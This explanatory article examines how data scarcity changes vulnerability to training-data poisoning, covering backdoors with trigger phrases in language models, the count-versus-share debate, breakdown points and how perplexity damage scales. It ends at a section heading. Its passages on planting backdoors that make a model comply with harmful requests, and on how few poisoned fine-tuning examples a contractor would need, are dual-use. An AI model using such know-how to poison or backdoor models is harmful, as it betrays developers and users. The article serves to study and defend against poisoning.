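# How data scarcity changes vulnerability to training data poisoning

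## Poisoned examples, triggers and three kinds of data scarcity

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine learning model by planting examples in the data from which it learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for spotting computer worms. Since then researchers have poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition systems and large language models, which power chatbots. It isn't obvious whether an attacker needs less poisoned data when training data are scarce. Each planted example has less competition, so less may be enough, but the answer depends partly on which of two measures researchers use for the amount of poisoned data and partly on what "scarce" means.

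### Training sets and poisoned examples

A training set is the collection of examples a model learns from, such as emails labeled "spam" or "legitimate", photographs with names attached, or pages of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the examples. Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, someone trains the pretrained model further on a far smaller set for a particular job, such as answering customers in a company's style.

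Anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a pretraining set, but getting into a fine-tuning set usually takes access to the people who write or collect the data. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) add in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

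A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker planted or altered. Every other example is clean, including a photograph that an annotator mislabeled by accident. A poisoned example does not have to look wrong. When antivirus software labels a malware detector's training set, an attacker can submit files but cannot choose their labels, and Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that work under that restriction.

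### What attackers want

Spam filters provide the clearest examples of data poisoning. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to make SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam, unusable. The attacker sends emails containing a whole English dictionary, and the victim correctly marks them as spam and retrains the filter on them. The filter then treats ordinary words as signs of spam and sends legitimate mail to the spam folder, so the victim eventually switches it off. This is untargeted poisoning, which aims to lower a model's overall quality.

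The same filter is open to a less noticeable attack called targeted poisoning, which is meant to change the output on particular inputs. For example, a contractor who wants to win a bid sends the customer spam that contains the names of a rival firm, its products and its employees. After training on this spam, the filter still works for nearly all mail, but it may block the rival's offer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. In its experiments, comments planted in public discussions made models more likely to favor one of two rival entities.

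A backdoor is behavior that a poisoned model shows only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Suppose an office door has a camera that recognizes staff, and an attacker adds photographs of strangers to its training set, all wearing the same unusual sunglasses and labeled with the office manager's name. The camera may then open the door for anyone wearing those sunglasses, while working as before for everyone else. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition systems. In a language model, the trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt, and the unwanted behavior might be producing gibberish or complying with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse.

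Targeted poisoning and backdoors overlap. If someone plants a lie about an obscure village, the lie appears only when a user asks about the village, so the village's name acts much like a trigger. The distinction is still useful because the training set probably contains a few unpoisoned documents about the village, but typically none that contain a made-up trigger phrase.

For targeted attacks and backdoors, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a model that has learned to switch to German at a trigger phrase does so for 90 of 100 prompts containing the phrase, the rate is 90%. A high rate alone does not show that a model has a backdoor, since a model that always answers in German would score 100% without one. Souly and colleagues therefore also test prompts without the trigger and prompts with a phrase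 that resembles it.

Attack success rate is not a suitable measure for untargeted poisoning, where the damage is spread across everything the model does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measure how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text, and explicitly exclude attack success. So when two studies disagree about how much poison is enough, they may be measuring different outcomes or using different thresholds for the same outcome. An attacker who accepts a 50% success rate may need fewer poisoned examples than one who wants 95%.

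### Count and share

The poisoned count, *m*, is the number of poisoned examples in the training set. The poisoned share, *ε*, is that count divided by the size *N* of the whole set, clean and poisoned together:

*ε* = *m* / *N*

Fifty poisoned examples are 5% of a training set of 1,000 but 0.05% of a set of 100,000. An attacker who needs to poison 5% of the larger set has to plant 5,000 examples.

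When the dataset size is fixed, the effects of the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data can't be separated, because doubling one doubles the other. To find out which one determines an attack's success, an experimenter has to vary the amount of clean data as well. Souly and colleagues criticize earlier work on poisoned fine-tuning for not doing this and often reporting only the ratio. Their own main result, that roughly 250 documents can create a backdoor in models of very different sizes, concerns the count. Classical statistics instead uses shares, as in a method's breakdown point, which is the smallest corrupted share of the data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.

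Both measures depend on what is treated as one example. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, 204 attack emails made up 2% of the messages. But each contained a whole dictionary, so together they had about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the clean mail, or around 86% of all tokens. Counts depend just as much on the size of each example. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, concedes that an attacker who could guarantee getting one poisoned web page into the training set could always make the page longer.

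The poisoned share also depends on which training stage is counted. Fifty poisoned examples are 5% of a 1,000-example fine-tuning set but a negligible fraction of the billions of tokens used in pretraining. Someone defending a fine-tuning run usually cares about the share of the fine-tuning set.

### Three kinds of scarcity

A training set can simply be small, as is normal in fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, though the company is winding down its fine-tuning service and has closed it to new users. Predibase, which sells fine-tuning, calls 2,000 to 5,000 examples optimal.

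Data can also be scarce when a training set is huge but holds few clean examples on one subject. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Specialized datasets also have many subjects with few examples. In *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026), a system that suggests medical codes for clinical notes placed the right concept among its top ten suggestions 7.7% of the time if the concept occurred in one or two training notes, and 43.9% if it occurred in more than ten.

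Collecting more text does not reliably fix this scarcity. Kandpal and colleagues expected a corpus five times as large to help little, and found that facts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in separately collected ones too.

For a subject like this, the local share, meaning the poisoned fraction of the training examples that bear on one subject or input, is a better guide to what the model learns than the poisoned share of the whole set. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 20 of them about a rare disease, and an attacker adds 20 more about the same disease. The poisoned share of the whole corpus is then about 0.002%, while the local share for the disease is 50%.

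The remaining kind of scarcity is relative, meaning that there are too few examples for the difficulty of the task or the number of parameters. Telling invoices from holiday photographs takes fewer examples than telling two similar tumors apart, so 500 images may be enough for the first task but too few for the second. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the large language models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size, and that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens. Their work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 300 billion tokens for 175 billion parameters, or about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

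The figure of 20 is a guide for dividing a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text, not a threshold below which models fail to learn. It also assumes that more fresh text is available. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines the opposite situation, in which the stock of unique tokens is fixed but computing power is not, so developers enlarge the model or train on the same text repeatedly. Repetition leaves the number of poisoned examples in the corpus unchanged, but the model is trained on each one again with every pass.

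Data can be scarce in one of these senses without being scarce in the others. GPT-3's training set was enormous and covered well-known subjects amply, but it was small for the model's number of parameters. Llama 3 8B had about 15 trillion tokens for 8 billion parameters, or some 1,900 tokens per parameter. That is far beyond the rule of thumb, yet a little-known village could still have appeared in only three or four documents. A few hundred emails is a small training set, but it may be adequate in every other way for a filter that sorts one person's mail into two folders.

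These kinds of scarcity interact. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compares how language models trained on 10 million words and on 100 million words handle rare words that occur equally often in both sets. The models trained on the larger set handled those words better. How well a model learns a subject therefore depends on the number of examples about it and also on the rest of the training data, which helps the model interpret those examples.

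### What can happen as clean data shrink

As clean data shrink, an attacker might need a smaller number of poisoned examples, a smaller share, both or neither. For example, suppose an attack needs 200 poisoned examples in a training set of 100,000, a share of 0.2%, and the set then shrinks to 1,000. The rows below use invented figures to show what the attack might then need, and any row could in principle be the true one.

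| Poisoned examples needed in a set of 1,000 | Needed share | Change in count | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | smaller | smaller |
| 2 | 0.2% | smaller | none |
| 50 | 5% | smaller | larger |
| 200 | 20% | none | larger |
| 400 | 40% | larger | larger |

One of the four answers is impossible, because a smaller share of a smaller set is always a smaller count, so the share cannot fall unless the count falls too. Someone who thinks in shares will expect two examples to be enough, while someone who takes the 250-document result as a general law will expect the attacker to need 200. Even the bottom row is possible. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor, so removing it may leave the attacker worse off.

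The table describes a training set that shrinks as a whole. If clean documents on only one subject become scarce in a corpus of millions, *N* hardly changes, so the needed count and the needed share rise or fall together. The useful measure is then the local share, meaning the poisoned fraction of documents on that subject. Training a larger model on the same data makes the data scarcer relative to the parameters, but *N* stays the same, so count and share again move together. The disagreement over whether count or share matters concerns training sets of different sizes.

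For someone who fine-tunes on 3,000 examples, an attack that needs 1% of the set takes only 30 poisoned examples, which a single dishonest contractor could supply in an afternoon. If the attack instead needs 250 examples whatever the size of the set, the attacker has to control more than 8% of the data, and anyone who reads a random page of it has a fair chance of noticing. The difference also affects whether more clean data are worth buying as protection. Growing the set to 30,000 examples would raise the number of poisoned examples needed from 30 to 300 if the attack depends on their share of the data. If it depends on their count, the attacker still needs 250, which would now be under 1% of the data and harder to find. Where clean examples strengthen the poison, buying more could make the model more vulnerable.

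## The contamination model and the breakdown point

Statisticians studied bad data decades before the first attacks on spam filters. They were mostly concerned with accidents, such as a slipped decimal point or a faulty instrument. But they usually assumed the bad values would be the worst possible ones, so their results also hold for a deliberate attacker. They call the bad values outliers and usually write *n* instead of *N* for the size of the whole sample.

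### Adding bad examples or replacing clean ones

Peter Huber's 1964 model treats contaminated data as a mixture of two distributions:

(1 − *ε*)*P* + *εQ*

*P* is the clean distribution that the statistician wants to learn about, and *Q* can be any distribution. Each example independently comes from *Q* with probability *ε* and from *P* otherwise, so the poisoned share is *ε* only on average. With *ε* at 5%, a sample of 100 will usually contain between one and nine poisoned examples, and a sample of 20 has about a 36% chance of containing none.

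The attacker in this model may know *P* perfectly, but must choose *Q* without seeing the sample and cannot remove anything from it. Someone who posts web pages hoping a crawler will collect them is in roughly this position.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a harsher model called strong contamination, in which the attacker inspects all *n* clean examples and replaces up to *εn* of them with anything. A contractor with write access to a fine-tuning file could do this. The ability to remove clean examples matters most where few relevant ones exist. In the rare disease example, adding 20 poisoned documents to the 20 clean ones gave a local share of 50%, but replacing the clean ones would give 100%.

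Statisticians disagree about which version is the better measure. According to Serfling (2008), some prefer adding points because it avoids specifying which points the attacker replaces, while others prefer replacing points because it doesn't involve imagining any beyond the actual data.

When data is plentiful, an attacker gains little from seeing the sample. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any method that withstands an attacker who can't see the sample can be made to withstand one who can. The defender collects a much larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it, so the attacker can't know which examples will be used. In their guarantee, the size of the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size. A method that needs 100 examples might then need on the order of 100 million, so the guarantee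 doesn't help when data is scarce.

That figure is an upper bound, and the true requirement may be far lower. But Blanc and Valiant also show that some tasks do need a lot of extra data. One is estimating how many of a million possible values a source produces, when those it produces are equally likely. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes about a thousand examples if the attacker deletes examples without seeing them, and about a million if the attacker sees them first. This is probably because repeated values are the best clue to how many values there are, and a sample of a thousand contains so few repeats that an attacker who sees them can delete them.

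Estimating an average is much less sensitive to this. For the mean of a normal distribution, *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) reports that the stronger attacker can worsen the best achievable error by at most a logarithmic factor.

### The breakdown point of a mean and a median

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). He had a way to approximate how an estimate responds to small amounts of contamination, and wanted a measure of how far the approximation could be trusted. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), he recalled that the simplest measure was the distance to the nearest point at which the estimate becomes infinite.

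Hampel's definition concerns the limit of ever larger samples. The version for a sample of definite size comes from Donoho (1982) and Donoho and Huber (1983). Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, state it in terms of replacement:

breakdown point = (1/*n*) × the smallest number of examples whose replacement can push the estimate arbitrarily far

A dataset contains ten delivery times in minutes: 21, 23, 24, 26, 28, 30, 31, 33, 36 and 38. Their mean and median are both 29. For an even number of values, the median is halfway between the two middle ones. An attacker who wants deliveries to look slow replaces the shortest times, one by one, with a million minutes.

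| Times replaced | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 1 | about 100,027 | 30.5 |
| 2 | about 200,025 | 32 |
| 3 | about 300,022 | 34.5 |
| 4 | about 400,020 | 37 |
| 5 | about 500,017 | 500,019 |

A single bad number can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/*n*, or 10% here. The median rises but stays within the range of the clean values until the attacker has replaced five of the ten. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the median's general breakdown point as ⌊(*n*+1)/2⌋/*n*, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the attacker adds numbers instead of replacing them, the median stays within the clean range after nine additions but not after ten, when bad numbers make up half of the total.

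Some papers define the breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted data that an estimator can withstand, rather than the smallest share that can break it. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) uses this convention, so it gives the mean a breakdown point of 0. The same convention would give the median of ten numbers a breakdown point of 40% instead of 50%. The difference is negligible for large samples, but in a sample of ten it looks like a disagreement between papers.

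No reasonable method seems to have a breakdown point above one half. Suppose three of six numbers are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and the other three are the same numbers plus a million. Either group could be the clean one, and nothing in the data shows which. An estimate near either group would be off by about a million if the other group were the clean one.

This argument applies only to estimators that are translation equivariant, meaning that adding 5 to every number adds 5 to the estimate. Means and medians have this property. For estimators that lack it, the limit of one half does not apply. For example, someone who knows that no delivery takes over two hours can cap the estimate at 120 minutes, and then no amount of bad data can push it arbitrarily far. By the formal definition, the capped estimate has a breakdown point of 1, although enough bad data could still make it wrong by an hour and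 a half.

The breakdown point also depends on the values in the sample, and a changed value can cause breakdown without being extreme. Davies and Gather (2007) give an example using the median absolute deviation, a common measure of spread defined as the median distance of the values from their own median. Their sample has 11 values, five of which are exactly 1.3. If an attacker changes a single 1.0 to 1.3, six of the 11 values are identical and the median absolute deviation falls to zero, which statisticians also count as breakdown. The breakdown point is therefore 1/11, whereas it would have been 5/11 without repeated values.

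### When a bad example has limited size

Many kinds of data, such as restaurant star ratings, can only take values within a fixed range. The mean of such data is considerably less fragile than its breakdown point suggests.

Suppose each poisoned example can lie at most a distance *B* from the clean mean, and an attacker replaces *m* typical examples with ones at that distance, all on the same side. Each replacement moves the total by *B*, so the mean moves by *mB*/*n*. To move it by *δ*, the attacker needs

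*m* = *δn*/*B*

which is a share of *δ*/*B*, whatever the size of the sample. For example, a restaurant has an average of 4 stars and a rival wants to bring it down by 0.3 with one-star ratings. *B* is 3, so the rival has to control 10% of the ratings: 10 out of 100, or 1,000 out of 10,000. If the rival can only add ratings, the fakes still have to make up 10% of the final total.

This is the simplest argument for measuring attacks by their share of the data. With a hundredth as much clean data, the attacker needs a hundredth as many poisoned examples. But the argument depends on the limit *B*. Without a limit, a single example can move the mean by *δ* at any sample size *n* if it lies about *nδ* from the mean, a distance that grows with the dataset. Similarly, a single poisoned web page could make up for its rarity by being very long.

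The median can be used without limiting the size of the values, because a value of a million has the same effect on it as any other value above the middle. When the clean data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of a very large sample is poison lying far to one side, the median moves by about 0.14. With 1% poison, it moves by about 0.013.

### Sampling noise and the √(*d*/*n*) + *ε* rate

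Even with entirely clean data, an estimate is a little off. If the numbers follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of *n* of them typically misses the truth by about 1/√*n*. If each example is a list of *d* such numbers, the squared errors add up, and the estimated mean typically lies about √(*d*/*n*) from the true one. Poisoning contributes a second error, which for the best methods is proportional to the poisoned share:

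error ≈ √(*d*/*n*) + *ε*

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) proved in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* that, up to constant factors, some method achieves this rate and none can beat it. They state the rate for squared error, which is proportional to the larger of *d*/*n* and *ε*². Their upper bound assumes that the clean data are Gaussian with the same known spread in every direction, that the contamination follows Huber's model with *ε* below 1/5, and that *d* is small enough compared with *n*.

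The second term doesn't contain *n*, so more data won't shrink it if the poisoned share stays the same. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with two bell curves whose centers are about *ε* apart, so that they overlap almost completely. If the clean data come from the left curve, the attacker adds data where the right curve is higher, and vice versa. With suitable amounts, both attacks produce exactly the same mixture, so even an infinite sample can't reveal which curve the clean data came from.

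When *ε* is smaller than √(*d*/*n*), ordinary sampling noise is the larger of the two errors. Multiplying both sides by *n* turns this into a count: up to about √(*dn*) poisoned examples can hide in the noise. For a single number, so that *d* = 1, this gives

| Sample size | Sampling noise | Poisoned examples that can hide | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1% |
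| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

These figures are orders of magnitude because the theorem doesn't specify the constants, but they are about right for the median. The median of 100 clean values is typically off by about 0.13, and 10% one-sided poison moves it by 0.14. With 10,000 values and 1% poison, the typical error and the shift are both about 0.013.

As data become scarce, the number of poisoned examples that can go unnoticed falls, while their share of the data rises. A given share of poison does the same absolute damage in a small sample as in a large one, and the small sample's estimate is worse to begin with, so small samples are not safer. However, someone who looks only at the size of the error is less likely to notice that chance alone doesn't explain it.

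By the same formula, a fixed number of poisoned examples adds less error as the clean data grow. Ten poisoned examples are 10% of a sample of 100 but 0.1% of a sample of 10,000, so their contribution to the error falls from about 0.1 to about 0.001. If the theory of means carried over to language models, 250 poisoned documents should also matter less as a corpus grows, which is hard to reconcile with the 250-document result.

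When *d* is larger, a very good method can tolerate more poisoned examples without losing its clean-data accuracy. With 100 numbers per example and a sample of 10,000, it can tolerate about 1,000, ten times as many as before. The obvious method, taking the median of each coordinate separately, does worse. Chen and colleagues show that it keeps its clean-data accuracy only up to about √*n* poisoned examples, however large *d* is. The error in each coordinate is small, but an attacker can push all the coordinates the same way at once, so the errors add up.

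Throwing out examples that are far from the center doesn't solve this either. With 10,000 coordinates, an ordinary clean example lies about 100 standard deviations from the center, because so many small deviations add up. An attacker can place 1% of the data at that same distance, all in one direction, and move the mean by one standard deviation. The method in the theorem is Tukey's median, which looks for a point that lies near the middle of the data from every direction. Computing it in many dimensions is generally impractical. Diakonikolas and Kane credit two later papers, one of which they co-wrote, with the first efficient methods for problems of this kind.

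The figure of √(*dn*) also depends heavily on assuming that the clean data follow a bell curve, whose extreme values are very rare. If the clean data are known only to have limited variance, Diakonikolas and Kane give the unavoidable error as proportional to √*ε* instead of *ε*. Setting √*ε* equal to √(*d*/*n*) gives *m* ≈ *d*, so the number of poisoned examples that can go unnoticed no longer grows with the sample. With *n* at 10,000 and *d* at 1, a single value 100 standard deviations out moves the mean by 0.01 standard deviations, as much as sampling noise does. Under a bell curve one could safely discard such a value, but here it might be genuine and important. Classical theory can therefore produce a fixed count, though this one concerns the accuracy of a mean, not triggers.

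### Regression with many parameters

Scarcity relative to the number of parameters has a more drastic effect. Regression predicts an outcome from several inputs by giving each input a coefficient, such as so many dollars per square meter of a house. For a regression with *p* coefficients, the highest possible breakdown point is

(⌊(*n* − *p*)/2⌋ + 1)/*n*

| Examples | Coefficients | Examples the attacker must replace | Highest breakdown point |
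|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 476 | 47.6% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 456 | 45.6% |
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 26 | 26% |
| 100 | 90 | 6 | 6% |

With 90 coefficients, reducing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100 cuts the number of examples the attacker has to replace from 456 to 6, and the share from 45.6% to 6%. For the average star rating, the required share didn't change.

The reason is that some of the clean examples can't distinguish the true coefficients from false ones. Suppose someone fits 50 coefficients to 100 house sales. For any 49 of the sales, there is another set of coefficients, as far from the true set as the attacker likes, that gives exactly the same prices. Those 49 sales therefore provide no evidence for one set over the other. If the attacker rewrites 26 of the remaining 51 sales to match the false set, only 25 are left that match the true set alone. With 90 coefficients,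 only 11 sales can distinguish the two sets, so the attacker needs to rewrite just six to have a majority.

The formula follows from a general bound in the 2005 paper by Davies and Gather, and it holds under three conditions. The attacker replaces examples and may falsify inputs as well as outcomes. The method must be regression equivariant, which means that adding a linear function of the inputs to all the outcomes changes the fitted coefficients by exactly that function's coefficients. The inputs must also be varied enough that no more than *p* − 1 of them lie in any one lower-dimensional subspace, so that any *p* examples determine all the coefficients.

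It is also a ceiling, and the usual methods fall far below it. According to *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022), ordinary least squares and minimizing the absolute errors both have a breakdown point of 1/*n*. The second result may be surprising, since minimizing absolute errors is how one gets a median. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) explains that minimizing absolute errors protects against extreme outcomes but not against extreme inputs, which pull the fitted line toward themselves. Least trimmed squares does reach the ceiling, by fitting the coefficients to the roughly half of the examples they can match best and ignoring the rest.

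The condition about varied inputs fails when a feature is rare, and the consequences bear directly on subjects with few clean examples. Suppose 20 of 10,000 house sales involve a thatched roof, and the regression has a coefficient for it. The other 9,980 sales contain no information about that coefficient. If *k* examples have the rare feature, and no other subspace contains more of the data than the examples without it, the bound of Davies and Gather becomes

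⌊(*k* + 1)/2⌋/*n*

For *k* = 20, the attacker needs ten examples, which make up 0.1% of all the data but 50% of the examples that bear on thatch (the local share). If the dataset gained a million more sales of houses with tiled roofs, the attacker would still need ten examples, and they would be a smaller share of all the data. If the additional sales included thatched houses at the old rate, the attacker would need proportionally more.

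Linear regression is much simpler than a language model, which can learn something about thatch from documents about other roofs. Developers also commonly penalize large parameters when training models. A linear regression with such a penalty isn't regression equivariant, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. Hampel thought giving up exact equivariance was more reasonable in practice than insisting on it.

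The ceiling also doesn't apply to logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Davies and Gather work out a version with a penalty that discourages extreme predictions. If the inputs are varied enough, its breakdown point with *k* inputs and *n* examples is 1 − *k*/*n*. With 100 examples, that is 50% for 50 inputs and 10% for 90, so having many parameters and few examples lowers the breakdown point here too.

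### Damage without breakdown

A high breakdown point is a weak guarantee. If 40% of a very large sample is poison on one side, the median of a bell curve is off by almost a full standard deviation, but by the formal definition it hasn't broken down. A method that ignores the data and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest replacing "arbitrarily far" with a chosen distance and finding what share of contamination can move an estimate farther than that. This version also makes sense for quantities with a natural limit, such as a classifier's error rate, which can't exceed 100%.

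But a smaller threshold doesn't help with a backdoor if one measures only ordinary behavior, which the attacker wants to leave unchanged. Suppose the house-price regression has one more input, which is 1 if the listing contains a certain made-up word and 0 otherwise. No clean listing contains the word, so the clean data leave its coefficient undetermined. An attacker then adds one listing that contains the word, with a price a million dollars above what the other coefficients predict.

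Least squares gives the word a coefficient of exactly one million, because that fits the new listing perfectly and adds no error on the others. The other coefficients don't change, so neither do the predictions for listings without the word. This is true whether there are 100 clean listings or 100 million. A test on ordinary listings would show no damage, although anyone who puts the word into a listing can raise its estimated price by a million dollars. A neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs, so a backdoor will probably change its ordinary behavior slightly, but the change may be far too small to show up in a measure of overall quality.

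## How overall quality falls as the poisoned share grows

The natural way to study untargeted poisoning is to raise the poisoned share and measure how much worse the model gets. Halder and colleagues did this by pretraining the same language models with and without poisoned data.

### What the pretraining runs found

Their measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The damage Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

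Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

If poisoning raises the perplexity from 20 to 21, Δ is 0.05.

Halder and colleagues trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and inserted short poisoned chats between the clean documents until the chats made up a chosen share of the tokens. In each chat, the user's message contained one unusual character repeated ten times, and the assistant answered with random characters in one set of runs and in French in another. Such examples are normally used to plant a backdoor, but the fitted curves use only perplexity on clean text. Each poisoned model was compared with a clean one of the same design trained on the same number of tokens. A model with 10% poison therefore trains on 10% less clean text, so a little of the damage would occur even if the poison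 were harmless.

The damage roughly follows a power law:

Δ ≈ *Cε^a*

Halving the poisoned share halves the damage if the exponent *a* is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if *a* is 2. The fitted exponent is not a whole number, and it changes during training. It is near 1 early on, then falls in the smaller models and rises in the larger ones. At the end of the planned training, both *a* and *C* are higher for larger models.

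A larger model can therefore be more fragile than a smaller one at one poisoned share and less fragile at another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model has *C* = 1 and *a* = 1, and a large one has *C* = 3 and *a* = 1.3. At 10% poison, perplexity rises by 10% in the small model and 15% in the large one. At 0.1% poison, it rises by 0.1% in the small model and 0.04% in the large one.

### Why one would expect *ε*²

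A fractional exponent is odd because the simplest theory gives exactly 2. Take a model with a single parameter *θ*, a clean loss of *θ*² and a loss on poisoned examples of (*θ* − 1)². Clean data alone put *θ* at 0. With a poisoned share *ε*, training minimizes

(1 − *ε*)*θ*² + *ε*(*θ* − 1)²

which is lowest at *θ* = *ε*. So 1% poison moves the parameter by 0.01. The clean loss at that point is only 0.0001, or *ε*², because a parabola is flat at the bottom and a small step sideways hardly raises it.

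Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters. The clean loss has no slope at the clean optimum, so only the poison pushes the parameters away, with a strength proportional to *ε*. The parameters move until the curvature of the clean loss balances that push, at a distance proportional to *ε*. Because the clean loss is flat where the parameters started, it rises with the square of that distance, and so in proportion to *ε*².

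The proof requires the losses to be smooth, the clean loss to curve upward in every direction, the kind of poison to stay the same as *ε* changes, and the model to start at the clean optimum. Under these conditions, only whole-number powers of *ε* can appear.

Without the last condition, the increase in clean loss includes a term proportional to *ε*. If the clean model in the example had stopped at *θ* = 0.5, where the loss has a slope, a shift of 0.01 would raise the clean loss from 0.25 to 0.2601, about a hundred times the increase at the optimum. Developers stop training language models well before any optimum, which fits the exponents near 1 early in training.

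The sum of a linear and a quadratic term can also look like a power law with a fractional exponent. If the damage were exactly *ε* + 10*ε*², it would be 0.011 at 1% poison and 0.2 at 10%, and a power law through those two points would have an exponent of 1.26. Halder and colleagues don't think a linear term is enough to explain the exponents of the larger models, and look for the cause in rare, extreme examples.

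### Heavy tails and a cap on influence

Data are heavy-tailed when extreme values are fairly common. In the regression that Halder and colleagues analyze, a clean example's size is the square of its input, suitably scaled, and the chance that this size exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*). A smaller *q* makes extreme values more common. One example in a thousand is larger than 10 when *q* = 3, compared with one in a hundred when *q* = 2.

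A learner can protect itself by truncation, which means capping the influence of any one example at some level *τ*. A low cap restrains the poison but also discards information from genuine extreme examples. When data are ample, the cap causes an error of about *τ*^(−(*q*−1)) and the poison one of about *ετ*. The two are equal when *τ* = *ε*^(−1/*q*), and squaring the resulting error gives damage of

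*ε*^(2 − 2/*q*)

The exponent is below 2 because the best cap depends on the poisoned share. As the share shrinks, the best cap rises, which gives each remaining poisoned example more influence, so the damage falls more slowly than *ε*². For *q* = 2, the error before squaring is √*ε*, the same as the unavoidable error in estimating a mean when the data are known only to have bounded variance.

### Damage when parameters outpace data

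The same regression gives a different result when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters. The regression has *P* parameters and *D* examples, and each example carries information about only one randomly chosen parameter.

Suppose first that there are no heavy tails and that a learner estimates 1,000 parameters from 3,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Each parameter has about three examples, and the learner averages them. Clean examples put the parameter at 0 and poisoned ones put it at 1. About 30 parameters have one poisoned example, so their estimates end up near 1/3, while the others stay at 0. The mean squared error is then about 0.03 × (1/3)², or 0.0033.

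With 3 million examples and the same 1% share, every parameter has about 2,970 clean examples and 30 poisoned ones. Each parameter ends up near 0.01, so the mean squared error is 0.0001. The average shift is also 0.01 in the small dataset, but it comes entirely from a few parameters whose local poisoned share is 33%. Squaring gives these large errors more weight, so the small dataset has a higher mean squared error. Halving the poison in the small dataset halves the number of parameters it reaches, so the error is proportional to *ε*, rather than to *ε*² as in the large dataset.

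Heavy tails lower both exponents. In the scarce case a poisoned parameter moves by about *τ*, which makes the average damage from poison about *ετ*². The cap costs about *τ*^(−*q*), roughly the chance that a parameter's few examples include an extreme one. With the best cap, the damage is

*ε*^(*q*/(*q* + 2))

For *q* = 3 and with constants left out, the two formulas give:

| Poisoned share | Parameters and examples in fixed proportion | Ample data |
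|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.046 |
| 1% | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01% | 0.004 | 0.000005 |

The missing constants differ between the columns, so the figures don't show that scarcity makes 1% poison exactly 30 times as harmful. These constants don't affect how fast the damage declines as poison is removed. Cutting the poison from 1% to 0.01% reduces the damage by a factor of about 460 when data are ample but only 16 when they are scarce, so removing most of the poison helps much less when data are scarce. The reverse is true for data with extremely heavy tails (*q* below about 1.24).

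These figures cover only the extra error from the poison and the cap. Even without poison, about 37% of the parameters have no example when there are as many examples as parameters.

The boundary between scarce and ample data also depends on the number of poisoned examples. The ample-data formula assumes that a typical parameter receives many poisoned examples, which requires far more poisoned examples than parameters. If the dataset stays the same size and the poisoned share keeps shrinking, the number of poisoned examples eventually falls below that level and the other exponent applies. So the number of poisoned examples matters a little even for untargeted damage, but relative to the number of parameters rather than as a fixed figure like 250.

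Halder and colleagues prove both formulas for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, as the penalty shrinks to zero. They assume the learner picks the best cap for the actual poisoned share and the attacker's false labels grow with the cap. Their simulations agree with the predicted exponents for *q* between 1.5 and 4.

### How far this carries over to language models

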